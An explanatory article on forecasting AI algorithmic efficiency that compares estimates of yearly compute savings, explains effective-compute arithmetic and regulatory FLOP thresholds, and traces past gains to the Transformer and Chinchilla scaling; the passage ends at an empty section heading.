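# Forecasting AI algorithmic efficiency from investment growth and historical progress

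## What is being forecast, and why investment matters to it

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. It rises when researchers find better ways to build and train models, or better training data, so that developers can match last year's performance with less computation. Predicting how capable future models will be requires estimates of both algorithmic efficiency and the amount of computation developers will use. The amount of computation depends largely on spending. Efficiency also depends on spending, but less directly, because the same companies fund the research that raises it. Much of the difficulty in these forecasts comes from that indirect link.

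The forecast also matters to regulators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year, a model with the same capability as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and would fall below the threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier.

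### Compute, loss and efficiency

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's physical compute (C), measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run it had identified at the time.

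Measuring efficiency also requires a measure of performance. The simplest is training loss, which scores how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), usually in text that the developer has kept out of training. Lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, another measure of the same thing. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the models of 2026. These losses are for predicting OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with losses that another company measures on other text. For example, Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test data,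 but this doesn't mean that it predicts better than GPT-4.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A forecaster who tracks only loss would miss gains like the one from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1. The two models have almost the same loss, but o1, which had far more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, while GPT-4o scored 127.

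Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the training compute that base-year methods need to reach a fixed level of performance, divided by the compute that current methods need to reach the same level. A equals 1 in the base year. If today's methods need a tenth as much compute, A equals 10.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a case of about that size. Over nine months Meta rebuilt its training recipe, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. Its engineers then trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them (a curve that relates training compute to performance), and used it to estimate how many FLOP the new recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. The new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Because Meta compared its new methods with its own old ones, the figure measures one company's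 progress, perhaps partly from adopting techniques that its rivals already had, rather than the pace of the whole field.

Researchers can also measure this kind of gain by holding compute fixed and comparing performance. In a guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho converts the difference into an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

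Researchers describe the effect of a single change of method by its compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this gain as a ratio. If a model with the old algorithm needs three times as much compute to reach the same loss as a model with the new one, the new algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Gains from separate changes multiply if the changes do not overlap, so gains of 3 and 2 together raise A sixfold.

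These definitions are hard to apply consistently. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives an example from image recognition in which the estimated halving time of required compute differs by a factor of ten depending on the performance level chosen. The extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model may also differ from the compute that 2024 methods save in matching a 2020 model, though people often treat the two as one number. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because A includes gains from better data, so Ho prefers "software progress". When a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model, which understates the compute the method required.

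### How spending, chip prices and efficiency multiply

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = C × A

It answers the question of how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with base-year methods. A developer who doubles C while new methods halve the compute requirement has four times the effective compute. Physical compute splits further, into the money spent on a training run (S) and the number of operations that a dollar buys (H), which gives

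E = S × H × A

Epoch AI used this kind of split to project the training compute of future models, with conservative, median and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49 times. Multiplying these rates implies that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows between 15 and 16 times a year, and spending accounts for the largest single share of that growth.

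Different authors state such rates in different units, and a reader has to be able to move between them. Let M be the yearly multiple. Then:

- the growth rate g, the yearly change in the natural logarithm, is ln M;
- orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten, are log₁₀ M, or g divided by 2.30;
- the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / g, or 8.32 divided by g.

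If a quantity triples every year, g is 1.10, the rate in OOM is 0.48, and the doubling time is 8.32 / 1.10, or 7.6 months. The growth rate g differs from the ordinary percentage increase, which is 200 per cent for a tripling. Unlike percentage increases, the growth rates of the factors in a product add up to the growth rate of the product, as the table shows, and so do rates in OOM.

| Quantity | Yearly multiple | g | OOM a year | Doubling time |
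|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 20.9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, if it triples | 3 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 15.6 | 2.75 | 1.19 | 3.0 months |

The figure of three times a year goes back to work covering 2012 to 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had halved every eight to nine months. A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2^(12/T), which here is 2.5 to 2.8, and people commonly round this up to 3. Over five years, rounding 2.5 up to 3 raises the projected gain from 98-fold to 243-fold. A later estimate from Epoch AI, about six times a year, would give a gain of almost 7,800-fold over the same period.

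Converting a single case into a yearly rate takes even more care, because the result depends on the period chosen. Meta's tenfold gain is equivalent to about 21 times a year if measured over the nine months of rebuilding, but ten times a year if measured over the twelve months between the releases of Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark.

### Three routes from investment to progress

Investment affects a forecast in three ways. It pays for larger training runs, for researchers, and for the computation they use to run experiments.

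A larger training run raises C but does not produce a better algorithm. It can still raise the measured gain from known methods, because some of them save proportionally more compute at larger scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues. New methods come from researchers and their experiments. Forecasters usually combine the researchers, the experimental compute and, more recently, AI systems' own work into one quantity, research input (R).

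Researchers need so much compute, and the money to pay for it, because they often can't tell whether an idea will work on a large model without testing it on one. Ideas often work on a small model and fail on a large one; Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often this happens. The reverse occurs too. Teaching a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 in 2019, but it became very important for much larger models.

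Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that most of the compute they bought for research and development went into work other than the run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers. The remaining $2.9 billion, roughly, covered everything else, including salaries. On these numbers, a forecaster who counted researchers but not compute would miss a large part of what the company spends on finding better methods.

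Total spending therefore shows little about how much goes into any one of the three routes. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet most of the Claude models from 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the growth cannot have gone mainly into larger single runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

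A slowdown in investment can therefore reduce effective compute twice, immediately through smaller training runs and later through fewer discoveries. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this effect in a model of how long a task AI agents can complete. In their model, compute investment spills over into algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who accepts the model cannot slow the growth of C without also slowing the growth of A. The real strength of this spillover is still uncertain, and much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from different assumptions about it.

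### Why a steady trend may not continue

The easiest forecast extends past efficiency gains in a straight line. It assumes that whatever produced those gains will keep growing as before, which cannot be true of research input indefinitely. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and is now about $40 billion annualized. Five more years at that pace would take it past $40 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. It is harder to say when the growth must slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says current trends appear set to continue through 2030, whereas Whitfill and colleagues say it is unclear whether compute growth will last that long.

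Slower growth in research input matters more because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, leaving later gains that take more effort. If tripling efficiency each year required a research effort that was itself multiplying, then constant effort would bring smaller and smaller proportional gains. Forecasters express this relation as a research production equation. Easy ideas do not always come first, though. Pachocki notes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years, and thinks AI could conceivably find a great many of them as soon as 2027.

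AI labour is the main reason to think that the trend might accelerate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from the help of AI itself, according to AP. They were confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. They also warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. OpenAI attributes its own faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because gains from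 past investment will fade if investment slows, while AI labour could keep research input growing after budgets and hiring level off, at least as long as there is compute to run it.

A forecaster therefore first needs to estimate the past growth of A and how much of it came from larger runs and better data. The next steps are to project investment up to some ceiling and to estimate how quickly research uses up the easy improvements, which a record of individual improvements can help to check. The forecaster needs all of these estimates before projecting a path for A and looking in recent data for a break that AI labour may have caused. Earlier attempts, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, give some idea of how large an error to expect.

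## Measuring the past rate of efficiency gains

To measure the growth of algorithmic efficiency, researchers need models from different dates, the compute that went into each, and a way to compare their performance. Developers keep many compute figures secret, and a test that can distinguish between one year's models is often too easy for the next year's. Estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. Some of that spread is error, but much of it arises because researchers have measured different things.

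### From image recognition to language models

In a 2020 paper for OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much less compute later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. They trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of 44^(1/7), or about 1.7 times a year, which halves the compute needed every 15 to 16 months.

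The compute figures in this comparison are unusually reliable, because anyone can count the operations in a training run they control. The comparison's weakness is its target. Researchers had long surpassed AlexNet's accuracy by 2019, so the figure measures how much less compute an old capability required, and it would barely reflect a method that helps only with larger networks or harder tasks. It also covers only one field. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold fall in training compute over three years, or almost fourfold a year.

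For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) replaced the single target with an equation, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective over time. In simplified form it is

L = L₀ + a / (N × e^(g_N t))^u + b / (D × e^(g_D t))^v

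Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), D is the number of tokens of training text, and t is the time in years since the base year. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The equation is an ordinary scaling law with two exponential terms added, which mean that a developer who wants the same loss a year later needs e^(g_N) times fewer parameters and e^(g_D) times fewer tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year. The central estimate is that the required compute halves about every eight months, which gives g_N + g_D ≈ 1.04 and a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains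 of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

Training runs grew larger as methods improved over those years, so a fit to the data can easily overstate the effect of one and understate the effect of the other. The equation also assumes that new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues reject in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Like any measure based on loss, it leaves out the later stages of training.

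### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks do capture those later stages, but they last only a year or two before the best models score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI, working with two researchers at Google DeepMind, found a way around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them all to one curve:

score = σ(s × (θ − d))

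Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The slope s depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, with zero set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, doubling every four to five months.

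A second equation brings in compute:

θ = k × ln C + q

The slope k is the capability gained each time training compute grows by a factor of e, and q is the quality of the methods. If q rises by Δq over a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δq / k).

The estimate then depends on k. Epoch AI estimated k within families of models that share one training recipe and differ in compute, so that improvements in methods would not bias it. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Subtracting k × ln C from the capability of each frontier model leaves q, which rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

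A smaller k raises this estimate because better methods then account for more of the rise in capability, and each unit of q is equivalent to more compute. The estimated gain is 4× per year with the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 and 20× per year with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Epoch AI is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families and their confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1× to 50× per year.

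Other reasonable choices move the answer about as much. Fitting k to every model with a known compute figure gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7 times a year. This gain is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. A regression that estimates k and the yearly gain together gives a gain of about 20 times a year, but it has the same difficulty separating the effects of compute and methods. The choice of models also matters. The sixfold figure comes from following the most capable models at each date. Following the models with the highest q, which get the most from their compute, gives a gain of about nine times a year.

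A sixfold gain is thus a central estimate among several defensible ones, and the data do not rule out threefold or tenfold. A forecaster who treats 6 as a known constant ignores most of what the paper found.

### An estimate from two models

Comparing two models shows where such numbers come from. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. Suppose first that the two models are equally capable.

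- The ratio of compute is 2 × 10²⁵ / 3.4 × 10²⁴ = 5.9.
- The gap is 21 months, or 1.75 years, so g = ln 5.9 / 1.75 = 1.01.
- The yearly multiple is e^1.01, about 2.8, and the halving time is 8.32 / 1.01, just over eight months.

The match with the 2024 estimate of Ho and colleagues is a coincidence, because the assumption of equal capability is doubtful. If DeepSeek-V3 is the better model, DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with a smaller training run, and the compute saving is more than 5.9-fold. In Epoch AI's equation, a capability gap of Δθ is equivalent to a factor of exp(Δθ / k) in compute. Suppose the gap is 0.2 units, slightly more than the 0.17 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same scale. With k at 0.168, the factor is 3.3, so DeepSeek would have needed only about 10²⁴ FLOP to match GPT-4. This modest gap would raise the total saving to 19-fold and the yearly gain from 2.8 to 5.4 times.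 The 2.8 figure is therefore a lower bound whenever the later model is better.

The bound holds only if the compute figures are right and count the same things. DeepSeek's figure is easy to check because the company published that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI has published no such numbers for GPT-4, so its figure is an estimate, and if the true value is lower, the saving is smaller. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, and the total excludes the compute used for R1.

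Comparisons of this kind need a long gap between the two models' releases. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took around five times less compute to train. This shows that two companies with access to much the same ideas can differ fivefold in how much compute they use. Treating the difference as a month of progress would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year, as Epoch AI points out.

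### Catching up with earlier models

With enough models, researchers can repeat the two-model comparison at many levels of capability. For each level, they find the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fit a line through the results. The slope measures catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability.

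Epoch AI used this method to check its main estimate. It sorted models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide, and found yearly efficiency gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The result depends heavily on where the bands fall. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 units gives a 300-fold yearly gain, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives a 10-fold gain. Epoch AI reports this check in an appendix to the paper and describes the method as quite unreliable.

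Another analysis from December 2025 applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and estimated a separate slope at every fifth point of the index. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 16. A weighted mean, using weights the author chose by judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 57.

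The higher estimate, a weighted mean of 57 times a year, depends heavily on one level of the index. At a score of 45, six record-setting models from February to September 2025 give a slope of 4.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 30,000-fold. Without that level, the weighted mean falls to about 25 times a year. The median hardly depends on any single level, so it is the better summary.

A critic of the analysis argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The author repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell to 44x a year and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, but thought the mean had changed a lot for the removal of two models.

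Even the rerun can include only models with a usable compute estimate, which excludes many closed ones. OpenAI's o1 may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line at that level starts too high and falls too steeply. The critic proposed giving two rates, one for catching up with compute-heavy models such as Grok and Llama, and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That would be more informative than an average that describes neither case, although the second rate needs compute figures that closed developers withhold.

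The author and the critic gave fairly similar estimates of catch-up progress. The author expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic's central forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold fall. Both thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress because that figure is based only on pretraining.

Catching up can easily be faster than advancing the frontier. Once a capable model exists, other developers can train on its outputs, they know the capability is possible, and the methods behind it tend to leak or be published. None of this helps a developer trying to go beyond the frontier. The relevant quantity for that developer is how much new methods improve a model of a given size, which no one can observe directly. The ideal test would have been to train an enormous model in 2012 with the methods available then.

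### How training practices bias the slope

Errors distort the measured rate of efficiency growth only if they grow or shrink over time, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when comparing dates. Several training practices may introduce such errors, because they became more common during the period that the newer estimates cover.

Distillation is the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs. Analysts usually leave out the larger model's compute, so if distilled models become more common, the compute needed for a given capability will appear to fall too fast. Epoch AI excluded distilled models from its main estimate. Including them lowered the estimated yearly gain from six times to five times, so in that sample the effect was small and opposite to the expected direction. But the same change added a fourth model family to the estimate of k, which blurs the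 comparison, and nobody outside the companies knows which models were distilled. The paper mentions the possibility that OpenAI distilled o3, a frontier model when it appeared, partly from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) raises the same problem, and there is no agreed threshold for how much should disqualify a model.

Whether distillation biases the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on what the rate is used for. A forecast of how soon a small company could build today's best model should include gains from distillation, because the company will use it, but a projection of the frontier should leave them out.

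Training aimed at particular benchmarks raises scores more than it raises general ability, and so do test questions leaked into training data. If either becomes more common each year, later models look more capable than they are and the estimated slope is too steep. Epoch AI looked for this effect by comparing recent benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score with those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37 depending on which benchmark anchored the scale.

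Even so, an advantage of 0.12 units is large enough to affect an efficiency estimate. With k at 0.168, it is equivalent to a factor of exp(0.12 / 0.168), or about 2, in compute. If the later model in a two-year comparison had this advantage and the earlier one did not, a true gain of 4.2 times a year would be measured as 6 times a year. The test also compares groups of benchmarks at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the advantage has been growing.

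Post-training biases loss-based and benchmark-based estimates in opposite directions. Loss doesn't capture the gains from post-training, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Loss and the index can even rank models differently, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 on the index against o3's 149. The index scores are only roughly comparable because they come from tests with different settings, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

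On Epoch AI's scale, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, scores 2.22. With the usual k, that gain is equivalent to using about eleven times as much training compute. Not all of it is algorithmic efficiency, because the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that lets the model write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models get part of their performance from compute used when they answer, which C does not include. Benchmark-based estimates therefore include some gains that require extra compute each time the model runs.

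### Errors in estimates of training compute

Analysts usually estimate training compute from a model's likely size and amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran, when they don't have the developer's own figures. Developers of closed models rarely disclose any of these. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day and added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

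An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how large the error can be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reply, Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov now thought that Anthropic had probably used the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips rather than 50,000, and had trained in a 16-bit number format, which roughly halves each chip's operations per second compared with the 8-bit format assumed earlier. Together these changes cut the estimate about fourfold. Both numbers are guesses, inferred partly from Anthropic's likely profit margins.

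It does not follow that estimates of efficiency growth have been too low. Suppose that analysts overestimate compute by a factor m, which may change over time. The compute they record is m × C, and the efficiency growth they measure at a fixed capability is

measured g = true g − (yearly change in ln m)

If m is constant, the last term is zero and the slope is correct, even if every compute figure is wrong. The same is true of the method based on q, because overestimating compute by a factor of m lowers q by k × ln m, and dividing by k to convert back to compute gives the same correction.

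Take a true gain of six times a year, measured over three years.

| Error in compute estimates | Measured yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Three times too high throughout | 6.0 times |
| Correct at the start, three times too high at the end | 4.2 times |
| Three times too high at the start, correct at the end | 8.7 times |

The middle case seems the most likely for closed models. Developers used to publish more about their models, and if a company holds its training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, an analyst who assumes that compute keeps growing on trend will overestimate it by more each year. Efficiency would then have grown faster than estimates based on public data. But Kaplan did not publish a compute figure for each model, so no one outside Anthropic can calculate how m has changed. The error may also be limited to one company, and correcting it would hardly change an estimate based mainly on open models,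 for which developers publish the model size and the amount of training data.

Mixing open and closed models can also distort the estimated trend. If compute estimates are accurate for open models but too high for closed ones, the slope will change with the share of closed models in the sample, even if each group's error stays constant.

Public data allow a rough check, for OpenAI, of Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability on the benchmark scale rose by 1.05 units in 2.4 years. Dividing by k gives a rise of 6.25 in the natural logarithm of effective compute. GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, if the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 is right and GPT-5 took a fifth as much. That is five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and ln 5 is 1.6, so physical compute accounts for about a quarter of the rise. Better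 methods account for the other three quarters, which is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 6.9 each year. Using Llama 2's k instead would give a yearly gain of 4.6 times, and using Llama 3.1's would give almost 20 times.

Across all the frontier models in Epoch AI's sample, better methods account for a smaller share, 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year. This makes sense because the wider sample includes developers such as xAI that relied more on very large training runs. Kaplan's statement is believable for Anthropic, but the same split doesn't apply to the whole industry.

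### What each estimate measures

The right estimate depends on its use. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower their compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家. How long the lower threshold would cover a given capability depends on the catch-up rate, which measures how fast the compute needed to match that capability falls. At 16 times a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in ten months; at three times a year, this takes about two years. Projections of the frontier should instead use estimates based on the most capable models, which centre on about six times a year but are compatible with three. Catch-up rates include gains from distillation, so using them to project the frontier would assume that distillation can take developers beyond the best existing model.

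| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, main estimate | Training compute for a given benchmark capability, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, k from all models | The same, probably crediting too much to compute | 2.7 times | 1.1–6.5 |
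| Epoch AI, highest q | The same, models that get the most from their compute | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Epoch AI, regression | Average yearly gain across models, estimated jointly with k | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Epoch AI, direct check | Catch-up within bands of capability | 10 times (median) | 2–400 |
| December 2025 catch-up analysis | Catch-up at fixed index scores, including post-training and distillation | 16 times (median), 57 times (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 across levels |
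| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | Catch-up between two models, assuming equal capability | 2.8 times | Lower bound if the later model is better |

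## How much of the past trend depended on larger runs and better data

The estimates in the last section treat efficiency as growing with time. That growth could come from a steady stream of inventions that each reduce the compute needed for training, from a single scale-dependent invention whose benefit increases as developers make their training runs larger, or from better training data. A forecaster needs to know how much each contributed, because a slowdown in spending would affect them differently.

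### Most inventions saved little compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to trace a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They took that figure from the 2024 work of Ho and colleagues. It is rough, since an eight-month halving time over all eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold.

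The researchers started with a language model of only 3.6 million parameters, built as a Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. They ran ablations, swapping one modern component at a time for an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training adjusts the model, changed it by less than 5 per cent. The two largest gains came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it (1.87-fold) and from replacing plain gradient descent with an optimiser called AdamW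 (1.67-fold).

These gains also overlap. If the separate gains multiplied, four of the changes would improve efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four at once reduced it by only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. An old component tested among new ones looks worse than it was, so multiplying published gains will probably overstate the total.

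The researchers used other people's estimates for inventions that are hard to test in such a small model: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.68-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3-fold for better data. Even with these included, the total at small scale is less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

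### The Transformer's growing advantage

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for Transformers and C^(−β) for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(α/β). The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is therefore

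f(C) = constant × C^ε, where ε = α/β − 1

If the two exponents are equal, ε is zero and the gain is scale-free, meaning it is the same in small and large runs. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain rises with compute.

The experiments suggest a larger exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. But a Transformer with the older components scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the gain from replacing those components hardly depends on scale.

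A second scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to add parameters. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but more and more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. They did not measure this gain experimentally, and their calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice until the newer result appeared, which nobody has established for many of the models.

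| Source of gain, at 2023 compute levels | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other inventions counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. For example, the Transformer's gain of 352 times makes up ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72 per cent, of the total. The total gain of 3,360 times is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year, and the 22,000 figure is 6.5 times as large.

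When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, growth in compute alone can look like algorithmic progress, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in the compute used to train them, which grows at its historical rate. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer.

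### What happens when compute stops growing

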